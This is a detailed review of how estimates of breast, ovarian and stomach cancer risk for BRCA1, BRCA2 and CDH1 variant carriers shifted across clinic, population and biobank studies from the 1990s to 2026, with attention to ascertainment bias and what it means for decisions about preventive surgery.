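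The 20/80 example supports this argument. In it, a carrier whose two carrier sisters both had breast cancer has a 76% risk. Quoting her the population average of 50% would be a serious error. If she would choose surgery at any risk above 60%, that figure would lead her to wrongly decline it.

Evans, Shenton and colleagues (2008), in *Penetrance estimates for BRCA1 and BRCA2 based on genetic testing*, studied 385 families with BRCA variants seen by genetics services in Manchester and Birmingham, including 904 women known to be carriers from tests or family relationships. Breast cancer risk by age 70 was 68% for BRCA1 carriers and 75% for BRCA2 carriers, rising to 79.5% and 88% by age 80. They concluded that women who test positive in high-risk families face risks consistent with the original linkage estimates.

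Some of their best evidence, like that of the 1993 linkage study, was that few healthy older relatives had the variant. In the BRCA1 families, only 2 of 26 healthy women aged 60 or over had it. If half of carriers developed neither breast nor ovarian cancer, the expected number would have been about 9. In the BRCA2 families, 4 of 23 had it, compared with an expected 8 or so. The numbers are small, but they do not depend on anyone remembering a relative's illness.

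Evans and colleagues also followed women after their families had come to the clinics. Excluding index cases, 2.5% of proven BRCA1 carriers and 2.7% of proven BRCA2 carriers developed breast cancer each year. Including a share of the untested relatives lowered the rate to about 2%. Because each year's rate applies only to women who are still healthy, 2% a year from age 30 to 79 produces a cumulative risk of about 64%, well below the main estimates of 79.5% and 88%. Evans and colleagues mistakenly wrote that it would, if anything, imply a higher risk than those estimates. Over the 40 years from 30 to 70, rates of 2% to 2.7% give a risk of 55% to 67%. The follow-up therefore supports a high risk in clinic families, but not clearly one as high as the main estimates.

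The main estimates may also be too high because clinics had chosen families with several cancers. Evans and colleagues left the index case out of the count but kept her ill relatives in it. They acknowledged that critics might want a further correction and that the confidence intervals should be wider.

They also defended the higher figures by arguing that risk seemed to be rising. With index cases excluded, about 22% of carriers born since 1940 had breast cancer by age 40, compared with 8% of those born from 1900 to 1920. An average over several generations could therefore understate the risk for a woman in her twenties. Selection accounts for some of the apparent rise, though. When index cases were included, the figure for women born after 1960 was 40%. Families may also have forgotten or never recorded some cancers among women born early in the century.

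Evans and colleagues objected strongly to the US estimates of 46% and 43%. The US team had assumed that 5% of non-carriers got breast cancer by 70, while the current figure was nearer 8%. Evans and colleagues suggested that correcting this might raise the estimates to 74% and 69%. Multiplying the original risks by 8/5 gives those numbers, but risks cannot be scaled that way, because a 70% risk would become 112%. Multiplying the yearly rates instead gives about 63% and 59%. Even these figures are right only if carriers' relative risk would have stayed the same had the US team used a higher rate for non-carriers, which is doubtful.

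In *Variation in breast cancer risk in BRCA1 and BRCA2 mutation carriers*, Rebbeck and Domchek (2008) agreed that no single risk figure is correct for all women. Their main reservation about the 2008 study by Begg and colleagues was that its families might not resemble those of women who had genetic tests. Guidelines did not recommend testing women without a significant family history, and insurers did not routinely pay to test them. Begg and colleagues, however, thought cheaper technology might one day make widespread screening routine. The high estimates suited the women clinics were testing in 2008, but broader testing would find more carriers for whom those estimates were too high.

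### The dispute over the 82% estimate

In October 2003 Mary-Claire King, the geneticist whose group had first placed BRCA1 on chromosome 17, published an estimate that seemed to contradict the trend toward lower estimates. She and her colleagues tested 1,008 Ashkenazi Jewish women with breast cancer at 12 cancer centers in the New York area, regardless of family history. They found 104 carriers and tested the carriers' relatives instead of assuming that half had the variant. *Breast and ovarian cancer risks due to inherited mutations* (2003) put the lifetime risk of breast cancer at 82%, as high as in families with many cases. According to the University of Washington's *Study pinpoints high rate of cancer among people with genetic mutations* (2003), carriers had a 20% risk by age 40, 55% by 60 and more than 80% by 80.

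Half of the 104 carriers had no close relatives with breast cancer. Nearly all of them had inherited the variant from their father. Men rarely develop breast cancer, so when the variant comes from the father, a small family may have no earlier cases to alert the carrier. In a report by the Progress Educational Trust, King described the risks as high. Her team found that carriers without a family history had the same risk as those with one.

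This finding is hard to reconcile with the variation that Begg and colleagues later found, but it is a reminder that a carrier may have no ill relatives either because her family's risk is low or because she has no sisters and inherited the variant from her father. Only a low family risk is reassuring. The same problem affects the study by Begg and colleagues, in which 58% of carriers had no close relative with breast cancer. Rebbeck and Domchek pointed out that the study did not report how many of those carriers had no sisters or daughters.

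California Healthline's *BRCA Genetic Mutations Sharply Raise Risks of Breast and Ovarian Cancers* quoted press coverage predicting that King's study "should settle a simmering controversy". Within weeks, two groups of scientists disputed it in letters to the journal *Science*. California Healthline's *Letters To the Journal Science Raise Concerns Over 2003 Breast Cancer Study* reports their objections that King's team had found its carriers through patients, which could inflate the risk estimate, and had relied on those patients to say which relatives had been ill. The critics also cited the 22 pooled studies, which averaged 65% and 45%. Sholom Wacholder of the US National Cancer Institute said the true risk might be closer to 50% than to 80%.

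Part of this gap came from comparing different ages, since 82% was the risk by age 80 and the pooled figures were risks by 70. Antoniou, Pharoah and colleagues, who had also done the pooled analysis, made a fairer comparison in *Breast and ovarian cancer risks to carriers of the BRCA1 5382insC* (2005). They used only the families in the 22 studies that had one of the three common Ashkenazi variants, and compared risks by age 70. Their estimate for the BRCA1 variants was nearly the same as King's, at 67% against 69%. Their estimate for the BRCA2 variant was 43%, against 74% in King's study. This difference was statistically significant, although the 43% came from families of only 52 index cases and had an interval of 14% to 62%.

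King replied that her estimates were not too high, and that the precise level of risk mattered much less than the fact that it was very high. The difference between 50% and 80% matters only to a woman whose threshold for choosing surgery lies between them, which means that she considers an unnecessary operation between one and four times as bad as a necessary one is good. Rebbeck and Domchek asked whether women would decide differently at a 40% lifetime risk than at 60%, but left the question open.

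A single alarming number can also discourage a woman from working out her threshold. California Healthline reported that requests for genetic testing rose significantly after King's study. It quoted breast cancer expert Susan Love as saying that many women who learn they are carriers "figure they're done for" and ask for everything possible, which often means having their breasts and ovaries removed.

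### How much the statistical method matters

If family history alone explained the differences between studies, clinic families would give higher estimates than the relatives of unselected patients. The Manchester and Birmingham families did, but the US families did not. In 2004, Marroni, Aretini and colleagues studied 568 Italian families tested at five clinical centers in *Penetrances of breast and ovarian cancer in a large series of families*, and these families did not give higher estimates either.

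| Families studied | Breast cancer risk by 70, BRCA1 | Breast cancer risk by 70, BRCA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Linkage families (1995 and 1998) | 85% | 84% |
| New York patients' families (2003) | 69% | 74% |
| English clinic families, Evans and colleagues | 68% | 75% |
| Families of unselected patients, 22 studies (2003) | 65% | 45% |
| Washington volunteers' families (1997) | 56%, both genes together | 56%, both genes together |
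| US families, mostly from clinics (2006) | 46% | 43% |
| Italian clinic families, Marroni and colleagues | 39% | 44% |
| Families of patients with cancer in one breast, Begg and colleagues | 36% | 47% |

The Italian sample included many families with only a mild history of cancer, which may partly explain its low estimate. Statistical choices also make a large difference. *Bias Correction Methods Explain Much of the Variation Seen* (2015) applied a range of published methods to the same BRCA families from one cancer clinic. The methods differed in whether they included the index cases and untested relatives, and in how they corrected for ascertainment. Estimated risk by age 70 ranged from 35% to 83% for BRCA1 carriers and from 41% to 86% for BRCA2 carriers, almost the full spread of the published estimates.

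The researchers also tested the methods on simulated families whose true risk they knew. The errors ranged from 38% below the true value to 16% above it, so for a true risk of 60%, one method could give 37% and another 70%. The most accurate method included the index cases and a proportion of the untested relatives, corrected for bias, and came within about 2% of the true value on average. Because the simulated families resembled those of one clinic, this ranking may not hold for volunteers or unselected patients. But the simulations do show that correcting too much for bias can make an estimate too low, just as correcting too little can make it too high. Evans and colleagues had already described the population figures as "possibly over-corrected".

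### Penetrance estimates inside BRCAPRO

By this time penetrance estimates also influenced who could have a genetic test. Counselors used BRCAPRO, a program that calculates the probability that a person carries a BRCA variant. Its main inputs are the person's family history of breast and ovarian cancer, how common the variants are in the population, and the risk of each cancer by age for carriers and non-carriers. BRCAPRO combines them with Bayes' rule:

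odds of being a carrier = prior odds × P(family history | carrier) / P(family history | non-carrier).

The prior odds depend on how common the variants are in a woman's population. If a family history is 50 times as likely for a carrier as for a non-carrier, an Ashkenazi woman with that history has a 57% chance of having a variant, while other women with the same history have only about a 7% chance.

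Penetrance affects the second part of the formula. If 85% of carriers have breast cancer by 70, 15% reach that age without it, compared with 60% if penetrance is 40%. BRCAPRO would therefore put a healthy 70-year-old's odds of being a carrier a quarter as high with the 85% figure as with the 40% figure. Overestimating penetrance makes the program underestimate the chance of a variant in families with many healthy women.

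BRCAPRO's default penetrance curves came from published estimates. In 2004, Marroni and colleagues found that its BRCA1 curve for breast cancer was higher than their data from 568 Italian families supported. They had test results for the families, 133 of which had a variant. They tried thousands of possible penetrance curves and kept those with which BRCAPRO would best have predicted the results. Like the linkage analyses, this method accounts for researchers having chosen families with many cancers. The best curves gave a breast cancer risk by age 70 of 39% for BRCA1 carriers (interval 27% to 52%) and 44% for BRCA2 carriers (29% to 58%).

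The American Society of Clinical Oncology had advised testing only people with at least a 10% chance of having a variant. With BRCAPRO's default curves, 263 of the Italian families met this threshold, and a clinic that followed it would have missed 32 of the 133 variants. With the new curves, 338 families met it, and the clinic would have missed 14. The missed carriers came from families with little cancer, which earlier penetrance studies had also lacked. A program that overestimated penetrance could therefore help keep such families out of the data for the next estimate.

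Marroni and colleagues tested the new curves on the same families they had used to fit them, so the improvement would probably be smaller in other families. They also had to assume how common the variants were, because their data could not determine both frequency and penetrance. When they assumed the variants were more common, the BRCA1 estimate fell from 39% to 34% and the fit improved slightly.

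Marroni and colleagues began preparing an Italian version of BRCAPRO, arguing that counselors need estimates for the kinds of families they see. The developers of the main program chose an international average instead, and in 2007 adopted curves from the meta-analysis of ten studies.

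## 2009–2026: BRCA risk in prospective cohorts and biobanks

Nearly all the estimates in that dispute were based on cancers that had already occurred in carriers' families. In a prospective study, researchers start with healthy women who have tested positive, follow them for years and count the new cancers.

### Following healthy carriers forward

Prospective studies avoid several problems with family histories. Researchers don't have to rely on a woman's memory of her aunt's diagnosis or guess whether the aunt was a carrier. They also don't have to correct for the cancers that led a family to seek testing, because those happened before follow-up began and aren't counted. But the women in these studies still come from families that had genetic testing.

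These studies also need large numbers of women, because only a few percent of carriers develop cancer in any one year. The prospective estimates published before 2017 were each based on fewer than 64 breast cancers. Kuchenbaecker, Hopper and colleagues (2017) reported the first large prospective estimate in *Risks of Breast, Ovarian, and Contralateral Breast Cancer*. They drew on 9,856 carriers who had joined studies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand, 94% of them through family cancer clinics. They excluded women who had already had cancer or a preventive double mastectomy, and those without follow-up data, which left 3,886 women with a median age of 38. Over a median of five years, 426 of them developed breast cancer.

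Most women contributed only a few years of data, so the lifetime risk combines rates from women of different ages. Among BRCA1 carriers, the number of new breast cancers per 1,000 women each year was 5.9 for women in their twenties, 23.5 in their thirties, 28.3 in their forties, 25.7 in their fifties, 25.0 in their sixties and 16.5 in their seventies. Ten years at each of these rates gives a total hazard of about 1.25, and

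1 − e^(−1.25) ≈ 71%.

Kuchenbaecker and colleagues reported a 72% risk of breast cancer by age 80 for BRCA1 carriers (interval 65% to 79%) and 69% for BRCA2 carriers (61% to 77%). The risk of ovarian cancer was 44% for BRCA1 carriers and 17% for BRCA2 carriers.

The estimates for age 70 are more reliable, because only ten of the 426 breast cancers occurred after that age. They were 66% for BRCA1 carriers (interval 61% to 72%) and 61% for BRCA2 carriers (55% to 68%), whereas the linkage studies had estimated about 85% for both. Women from clinic families therefore face a high risk, but probably lower than the linkage studies estimated. At the ages with enough data, Kuchenbaecker and colleagues also found no difference in risk between women born in different decades, which did not support the suggestion by Evans and colleagues that risk was rising from one generation to the next.

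The researchers counted cancers that had not yet spread beyond the milk ducts, and leaving these out lowers the risks by age 80 to 68% and 63%. They also stopped following women once they had a preventive mastectomy, and more women left the study this way (483) than by developing breast cancer. The calculation assumes that these women would otherwise have had the same risk as those who kept their breasts. If the women at highest risk were the most likely to choose surgery, the estimates are somewhat too low.

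Risk also depended on family history, as Begg and colleagues had found. Breast cancer developed by age 70 in 53% of BRCA1 carriers with no affected close relatives, aunts or grandmothers, and in 73% of those with two or more affected relatives. For BRCA2 carriers, the figures were 39% and 65%. Kuchenbaecker and colleagues warned that their overall estimates might not apply to women found to be carriers by screening the general population.

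### Carriers who never sought a test

UK Biobank had its volunteers' DNA sequenced regardless of family history of cancer, so its data include carriers who had never had a reason to seek a test. In 2023 Leigh Jackson and colleagues at the University of Exeter used these data for *Influence of family history on penetrance of hereditary cancers*. Among 246,591 women, they found 230 with a pathogenic BRCA1 variant and 611 with a pathogenic BRCA2 variant. Cancer registries supplied the diagnoses, including those from before the women joined. The women reported whether a parent or sibling had had breast cancer.

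The Exeter team estimated risk only to age 60, partly because the data for older ages were less complete. BRCA1 carriers had a 44.7% risk if a parent or sibling had had breast cancer and a 22.8% risk if not. For BRCA2 carriers, the figures were 24.1% and 17.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

BRCA1 carriers without an affected parent or sibling developed breast cancer at about 7.2 times the usual rate, compared with 10.3 times for those with one. Most of the increase was therefore present without a family history, so the team's conclusion that family history accounts for "much of the risk" from these variants is too strong.

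The team also warned about screening the general population. A University of Exeter press statement, *Women receiving inflated risks from genetic testing could undergo unnecessary breast surgery* (2023), said that women who learn of a variant outside a clinic may hear that their risk is 60% to 80%, when it could be below 20% if no close relative has had the disease. But the 60% to 80% range is lifetime risk, while the figure below 20% is risk by age 60, and only the BRCA2 estimate was that low.

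To estimate the harm from screening, the team counted 189 carriers who had developed breast cancer before 60, or one for every 1,305 women sequenced. About three times as many carriers had not. Because about 30% of carriers choose a double mastectomy, the team estimated that screening could lead to one unnecessary mastectomy for every case of breast cancer.

That ratio overstates the benefit of screening because it includes cancers in women who would decline surgery. If 30% of all the carriers had surgery, about 57 of those women would otherwise have had breast cancer before 60 and about 196 would not, which is roughly three and a half needless operations for each useful one. But stopping the count at 60 understates the benefit. Without surgery, many of the 196 women would develop breast cancer later, since the yearly rate in the clinic cohort was nearly as high for women in their sixties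 as for women in their forties.

### The critique and the reply

Manchanda, Evans and colleagues published a sharp critique, *Penetrance estimates of hereditary cancers in a population setting* (2024). Gareth Evans had led the 2008 study of English clinic families, and his co-author Antonis Antoniou was a senior author of the 2017 cohort study. The group agreed that family history affects a carrier's risk, but argued that even carriers without a family history remain above the thresholds for medical intervention.

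Manchanda and colleagues' clearest point was that the Exeter team had marked a line at 30% on its chart of risks by age 60, whereas guidelines from the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence use 30% as the threshold for high lifetime risk. Lifetime risk is necessarily higher than risk by 60. They calculated that the Exeter team's own relative rate of 7.2 for BRCA1 carriers without a family history implied a risk of about 60% by age 80.

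A rough calculation reproduces both figures. About 3.5% of the women in the Exeter analysis had breast cancer before 60. Mukhtar, Wilcox and colleagues (2024), in *Protein-truncating and rare missense variants in ATM and CHEK2*, give a 12% risk by 80 for women in general. If carriers' yearly rate is always 7.2 times as high, their risks are

by age 60: 1 − (1 − 0.035)^7.2 ≈ 23%

by age 80: 1 − (1 − 0.12)^7.2 ≈ 60%.

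The 23% that alarmed the critics and the 60% they gave in reply are therefore the same risk estimate calculated to different ages. For BRCA2 carriers without a family history, whose relative rate was 4.7, the same method gives a risk of about 45% by age 80.

The 60% figure is still a projection. It assumes that relative risk stays constant with age, an assumption the critics themselves had faulted in the Exeter analysis. In the 2017 cohort, BRCA1 carriers had 46 times the national rate of breast cancer in their thirties but about 5 times in their seventies. The critics' conclusion about the 30% threshold does not depend on the exact figure, because a woman passes 30% by age 80 if her rate averages 2.8 times that of other women, well below either of the Exeter team's estimates.

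Manchanda and colleagues also objected that the Exeter team had treated participants as if they had joined at birth. A carrier who reached 60 in good health could contribute 60 cancer-free years, while one who died young never joined. This approach lowers the estimated cancer risk, especially at young ages.

Jackson, Weedon and colleagues (2024) replied in *Response to Penetrance estimates of hereditary cancers in a population setting* that their registry data went back to the early 1970s and that more than 5,600 participants had had breast cancer before joining. This shows that they counted earlier cancers among survivors, but their data still left out women who had died before they could join. They acknowledged this and described their figures as a lower bound. They also said they regretted any confusion caused by the 30% line.

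One way to check for this problem is to analyze cancers diagnosed before people joined the biobank separately from those diagnosed after. Mukhtar and colleagues did this in UK Biobank for two other breast cancer genes, ATM and CHEK2, and the two sets of results were similar. That is reassuring for genes that raise risk moderately, but less so for BRCA1, which causes more cancers at young ages.

The reply also reported observed risks, which did not depend on a statistical model. Among carriers who had passed 60 by 2021, 33.9% with BRCA1 variants and 24.4% with BRCA2 variants had had breast cancer by 60. Averaging the modeled risks for women with and without a family history gives about 30% and 20%, so the model seems to have somewhat underestimated the risk. But the observed risks were far below those in the clinic cohort at the same age.

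| Breast cancer risk by age 60 | BRCA1 | BRCA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic cohort, all carriers | 56% | 53% |
| Clinic cohort, at least one affected relative | 62% | 56% |
| Clinic cohort, no affected relative | 43% (34–53%) | 39% (25–56%) |
| UK Biobank, all carriers, observed | 33.9% | 24.4% |
| UK Biobank, affected parent or sibling | 44.7% | 24.1% |
| UK Biobank, no affected parent or sibling | 22.8% (16–32%) | 17.9% (14–23%) |

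Family history explains only part of this gap. Among women without an affected relative, the clinic estimates are about twice the UK Biobank ones, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. UK Biobank did not ask about aunts or grandmothers, so it recorded some women as having no affected relative when the clinic cohort would have counted one. Excluding those women would probably have widened the gap. The clinic cohort's inclusion of the earliest cancers accounts for only a few percentage points of the gap.

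A woman in the clinic cohort with no family history of breast cancer may still have had a reason for a test, such as a relative with ovarian cancer. Jackson and colleagues described the healthy mother of a child with severe developmental delay. Doctors sequence her DNA only to explain the child's condition, and if they happen to find a BRCA1 variant, a cohort drawn from cancer clinics is a poor guide to her risk. The critics had cited the 2017 cohort as larger and more reliable, but they had no good answer to this point, because a larger cohort can still consist of women unlike her.

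### Healthy volunteers and missing carriers

UK Biobank is not representative of the population either. Of the roughly 9.2 million people invited, only 5.5% joined. According to *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*, 4.4% of participants reported poor health, compared with 9.3% of the eligible population. Li, Dite and colleagues (2025), in *Cancer incidence inconsistency between UK Biobank participants and the population*, found that cancer incidence among women in UK Biobank was 15% below the national rate. They warned that this could bias penetrance estimates and other research on absolute risk. That would include machine-learned risk models trained on the same volunteers.

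However, healthy-volunteer bias seems too small to explain the BRCA results. If carriers' breast cancer rates were also 15% too low, correcting them would raise the observed BRCA1 risk by age 60 from 34% to about 39%, still well short of 56%. The bias in breast cancer rates is probably less than 15%, because health-conscious women may also get screened more, which finds more cancers. Li and colleagues found that women who joined before age 45 had 13% more breast cancer than the national rate, although older women had less.

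Early deaths could matter more. The Exeter team estimated how many female carriers were missing from UK Biobank by comparing women with men, who inherit BRCA variants equally often but rarely get breast cancer. It found pathogenic variants in 840 of 246,591 women (0.34%) and 800 of 208,121 men (0.38%). If the true rates are equal, about 11% of the expected female carriers were missing, perhaps because they had died of breast or ovarian cancer.

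This is weak evidence about the size of the bias. The team called the difference statistically insignificant, but a standard test for comparing two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.01, so a gap this large would seldom arise by chance. The counts are consistent with anywhere from 2% to 20% of female carriers being missing. Men are also an imperfect comparison. BRCA2 variants raise the risk of prostate and pancreatic cancer, so some male carriers will have died before they could join, which would make the comparison understate the loss among women. Men and women may also differ in how a family history of cancer affects their willingness to volunteer. The comparison also can't show how many of the missing women had breast cancer.

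Jackson and colleagues replied that their estimates would not change substantially even if every missing carrier had had cancer, but the change appears substantial when calculated from their own numbers. The 189 breast cancers before 60 amount to 22.5% of the 840 female carriers. If women had the same carrier rate as men, there would be about 108 more female carriers. On the extreme assumption that all of them had breast cancer before 60, the share would rise to 297 of 948, or 31%, an increase of more than a third.

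Another way to deal with early deaths is to count only what happens after people join a study. Petitjean, Wilcox and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the performance of the Breast and Ovarian Analysis of Disease Incidence*, did this when they tested a widely used risk model on UK Biobank. Antoniou was one of the researchers, so the test did not come from the model's opponents. They followed 217,885 women who had never had cancer for up to ten years. Overall, the model predicted 1% fewer breast cancers than occurred. But among women with a pathogenic variant in any of eight breast cancer genes, it predicted 31% more than occurred (interval 14% to 50%), even though it took family history into account.

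Breast cancer developed in 14 of the 107 BRCA1 carriers and 64 of the 476 BRCA2 carriers, or about 13% of each group. Most of the volunteers were in their fifties or sixties. At the clinic cohort's rates for those ages, 20% to 26% would be expected to develop breast cancer over ten years. The BRCA1 figure depends on only 14 cancers, and the 31% excess covers all eight genes, so neither gives a precise correction for BRCA carriers. Deaths before UK Biobank began cannot explain the shortfall, because it is in new cancers among women who were healthy when they joined. Unusually healthy volunteers are not an obvious explanation either, because Petitjean and colleagues found that the breast cancer rate among women aged 50 and over in their sample was about 3% above the national rate.

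The evidence supports both the Exeter team's claim that carriers found by chance have a lower risk than those tested at clinics and the critics' claim that these carriers' lifetime risk is still high. For a BRCA1 carrier with no affected close relatives, the risk of breast cancer by age 60 probably lies between UK Biobank's 23% and the clinic cohort's 43%. The Exeter team suggested in 2023 that the true risk for unselected carriers lay between the estimates from the two kinds of study. If a woman's threshold for surgery falls between the two estimates, whether she has an operation can still depend on which study is used.

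### BRCA2 variants that only partly disable the gene

Carriers also differ in which variant they have. Most known high-risk BRCA2 variants cut the protein short. A missense variant changes one of the protein's building blocks, which may destroy the protein's function, weaken it or have no effect. In November 2026, a study led from the Mayo Clinic examined 70 missense variants that seemed to weaken the protein's function (Huang, Hu and colleagues, *Partially functional hypomorphic missense variants in BRCA2 are reduced penetrance pathogenic variants*).

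The BRCA2 protein helps cells repair broken DNA. The researchers put each variant into cells that lacked a working copy of the gene, cut the cells' DNA at a chosen place, and measured how many cells repaired the break. They scored the results from 1, the level of a known harmful variant, to 5, the level of the normal gene. The 70 variants scored between 1.49 and 2.50. Earlier work had shown that variants below this range were almost certainly harmful and those above it almost certainly functioned normally.

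Huang and colleagues then looked for these variants in the records of two US testing companies. They divided the variants into 34 with stronger effects, which scored below 2.0, and 36 with weaker effects. Women with one of the stronger variants had 2.4 times the odds of breast cancer in data from the first company, Myriad Genetics (interval 1.5 to 3.9), and 2.1 times the odds in the second company's data. Variants that cut the protein short in the same part of the gene raised the odds about 5-fold and 7-fold in the two datasets. The 36 weaker variants showed no sign of raising the risk.

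A Mayo Clinic press release, carried in OncLive's *Mayo Clinic Study Finds Some BRCA2 Gene Changes Carry Lower Breast Cancer* (2026), put carriers' lifetime risk of breast cancer at 20% to 25%, compared with 50% to 70% for more common harmful BRCA2 variants. It applied the lower range to all 70 variants in the group, but the study supports it only for the 34 stronger ones. The range is also narrower than the data justify. If women in general have a 12% lifetime risk and the odds ratio approximates the ratio of yearly rates, the confidence interval from the Myriad data corresponds to a lifetime risk of about 18% to 39%. Ascertainment bias could also inflate the estimate, although the Myriad analysis adjusted for family history.

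The difference could change decisions about surgery. Huang and colleagues write that doctors may recommend a preventive mastectomy to BRCA2 carriers with a lifetime breast cancer risk above 30% to 40%, but might not for women with these variants. The threshold for considering ovary removal is lower, at a 5% lifetime risk of ovarian cancer. Typical harmful BRCA2 variants carry a 17% risk, so a woman with a much milder variant could still be above the threshold. Nobody has yet measured the ovarian cancer risk for women with these variants.

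A laboratory report may not tell a woman which kind of variant she has. Under the current classification rules, 14 of the 70 variants qualify as "likely pathogenic", a label also used for variants with a much higher risk. Laboratories had previously listed eight of those 14 as uncertain. If laboratories update the label without giving a separate risk estimate, a woman who previously had no clear result could be told that her risk is 69%, when it may be closer to 25%.

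Only about one in 4,000 women tested by Myriad had any of the 70 variants, too few to have had much effect on earlier averages. But there may be more such groups. *Integrating enriched case data from national laboratory testing with population-based case-control analyses* (2026) found signs of possible reduced penetrance in 219 of 1,570 rare BRCA2 missense variants. Researchers had already identified a BRCA1 variant with a lifetime breast cancer risk of 20% to 30%. Each of the 34 stronger variants was so rare that Huang and colleagues had to pool them, so their estimate is an average, and some of the variants may be considerably more or less dangerous than that average.

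## 1998–2026: CDH1 and preventive removal of the stomach

The estimated risk of stomach cancer for CDH1 carriers fell from as high as 83% to about 10% or less, a much larger drop than in the BRCA estimates. People who have the preventive operation must eat and digest food without a stomach for the rest of their lives.

### Why endoscopy misses early cancers

In 1998 researchers traced stomach cancer in three Māori families in New Zealand to variants in CDH1, as van der Sluis, van Dieren and colleagues recount in *Current advances and challenges in Managing Hereditary Diffuse Gastric Cancer* (2024). The gene encodes E-cadherin, a protein that holds neighboring cells together. A carrier is born with only one working copy of the gene in each cell. If a stomach cell loses that copy, it stops making E-cadherin and can come loose from its neighbors. The resulting cancer is diffuse, meaning it spreads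 through the stomach wall as scattered cells rather than forming a lump. Women with a CDH1 variant also have a higher risk of lobular breast cancer.

At its earliest stage, T1a, the cancer consists of clusters of abnormal cells, called signet ring cells, in the stomach's inner lining. The clusters measure 0.1 to 10 millimeters (Cavallaro, Zanghì and colleagues, 2026, *Hereditary diffuse gastric cancer*), and the surface above them often looks normal. An endoscopist therefore takes biopsies from any suspicious spot and about 30 more at random.

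Van der Sluis and colleagues cite models in which around 1,800 random biopsies would be needed for a 90% chance of hitting at least one cluster. Each biopsy would then have about a 0.13% chance of success, and 30 biopsies would find cancer in fewer than 4% of patients. Endoscopists do better in practice. Salehi, Tjandra and colleagues (2026) report in *Endoscopic detection of signet ring cell carcinoma in CDH1 carriers* that 1.2% of random biopsies in Melbourne contained signet ring cells. At that rate, 30 biopsies would find them in about 30% of patients. But even expert centers miss many cases. *Endoscopic screening for identification of signet ring cell gastric cancer foci* reports that endoscopy found these lesions before surgery in 15% to 61% of patients, while pathologists find them in 83% to 97% of removed stomachs.

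### The estimates from 2001 to 2019

The first influential estimates, from 2001, put the lifetime risk of stomach cancer at 83% for women and 67% for men. Grace-Ann Fasaye, a genetic counselor at the US National Cancer Institute, gave these figures in DocWire News' *Examining the Lifetime Risk of Gastric Cancer*. A 2012 review, *Familial gastric cancer*, put the risk at 80% for both sexes. In 2015 another study estimated 70% for men and 56% for women by age 80. Women had the higher estimated risk in 2001 and men in 2015, which suggests that neither study had enough cases for a precise figure.

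The families in these studies had a lot of stomach cancer. Of three earlier studies that Roberts and colleagues reviewed, two mainly recruited families with at least three cases, and the families in the third had four on average. All the families in the 2015 study met clinical criteria that the International Gastric Cancer Linkage Consortium, a group of specialists, had drawn up in 2010. A family could qualify, for example, with two stomach cancers if one was a confirmed diffuse cancer diagnosed before age 50. The consortium wrote its criteria to find families likely to have a CDH1 variant, not to measure the risk for everyone who has one.

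As with BRCA, cheaper testing then reached other kinds of families, as laboratories began to sequence CDH1 along with dozens of other genes, often for women with breast cancer. In *Panel testing reveals nonsense and missense CDH1 mutations*, Huynh and Laukaitis (2016) described two families with pathogenic variants but no stomach cancer syndrome, and questioned whether every carrier was at risk of it.

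Roberts and colleagues made their 2019 estimate from families of this broader kind. They searched 109,139 samples at a US testing company and found 75 families with a pathogenic CDH1 variant. Only a third of the families fully met the consortium's 2015 criteria, and a fifth reported breast cancer but no stomach cancer. From the 41 families with complete family trees, they estimated the risk of stomach cancer by age 80 at 42% for men (interval 30% to 56%) and 33% for women (21% to 43%). A second US study that year, in which 39% of families met the criteria, estimated the risks at about 37% for men and 25% for women.

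Even these estimates were probably too high. Among carriers in the 75 families, 32 of the 75 index cases had had stomach cancer, compared with 21 of 163 relatives. The published method describes no step for excluding the index cases. Roberts and colleagues also calculated lifetime risk by multiplying the population risk by a single ratio. Male carriers had 57 times as many stomach cancers as expected for their ages, and 57 times a population risk of roughly 0.7% by age 80 gives 42%. This method is sound only if the ratio stays the same throughout life. Carriers in *Case Series of 11 CDH1 Families (47 Carriers)* developed diffuse stomach cancer at an average age of 42, compared with 63 for stomach cancer in the general population, and a ratio that reflects many early cancers will overstate the number of late ones.

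### The 2024 estimate

*Germline CDH1 Variants and Lifetime Cancer Risk*, published in the medical journal JAMA in June 2024, lowered the figure to about 10%. Ryan, Fasaye and colleagues combined records from the National Cancer Institute and five university centers, covering 7,323 people in 213 North American families, about five times as many families as in either 2019 analysis. Of these people, 883 had a pathogenic or likely pathogenic variant, and 123 of the 883 had had stomach cancer.

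The researchers used segregation analysis, which looks for the level of risk that best explains how a disease runs through family trees, and let the relative risk vary with age. At 30, a carrier was 33.5 times as likely as a non-carrier to develop advanced stomach cancer, but at 70 only 3.5 times as likely. The figure for age 70 is very uncertain (interval 0.4 to 30.3), but such a decline would make the 2019 multiplication overestimate the risk.

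By age 80, the estimated risk of advanced stomach cancer was 10.3% for male carriers (interval 6% to 23.6%) and 6.5% for female carriers (3.8% to 15.1%). For a carrier with three affected parents, siblings or children, it was about 38% (25% to 64%). Even this estimate was well below the 70% that doctors had once quoted to male carriers in general.

| Study | Families | Cancers counted | Men | Women |
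|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Selected for stomach cancer | Stomach cancer | 67% | 83% |
| 2015 | All met the 2010 criteria | Stomach cancer | 70% | 56% |
| 2019, Roberts and colleagues | 41 from a testing company | Stomach cancer | 42% | 33% |
| 2019, second US study | 39% met the 2015 criteria | Stomach cancer | 37% | 25% |
| 2024, Ryan and colleagues | 213 from six centers | All stages | 19.1% | 12.6% |
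| 2024, Ryan and colleagues | The same 213 | Advanced only | 10.3% | 6.5% |

The 2024 study has weaknesses that could make its risk estimate too high or too low. Yen points out that patients reported the cancers themselves, without confirmation from pathology records. Fasaye says people often call any abdominal cancer stomach cancer, while some families underreport stomach cancer. The families had also come to academic centers, usually because of cancer, so a carrier found by chance may have a risk below 10%. According to a summary on Universimed, the researchers lacked information about the effects of preventive surgery. Removing the stomach prevents advanced stomach cancer, so if the people at highest risk were the most likely to have the operation, the estimate is too low.

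### Broader sampling and a narrower outcome

Fasaye attributes the lower figure to including families tested for many different reasons and to counting only cancers that had grown beyond the innermost lining (stage T1b or further) or had spread to lymph nodes or other organs. Earlier studies counted every stomach cancer.

The estimated risk for men fell by about 60 percentage points between the 2015 and 2024 studies. The narrower definition accounts for about 9 of those points, since the researchers' second analysis, which included all stages, gave 19.1% instead of 10.3%. For women, it accounts for about 6 of 50 points. Most of the fall therefore came from the choice of families and the statistical method.

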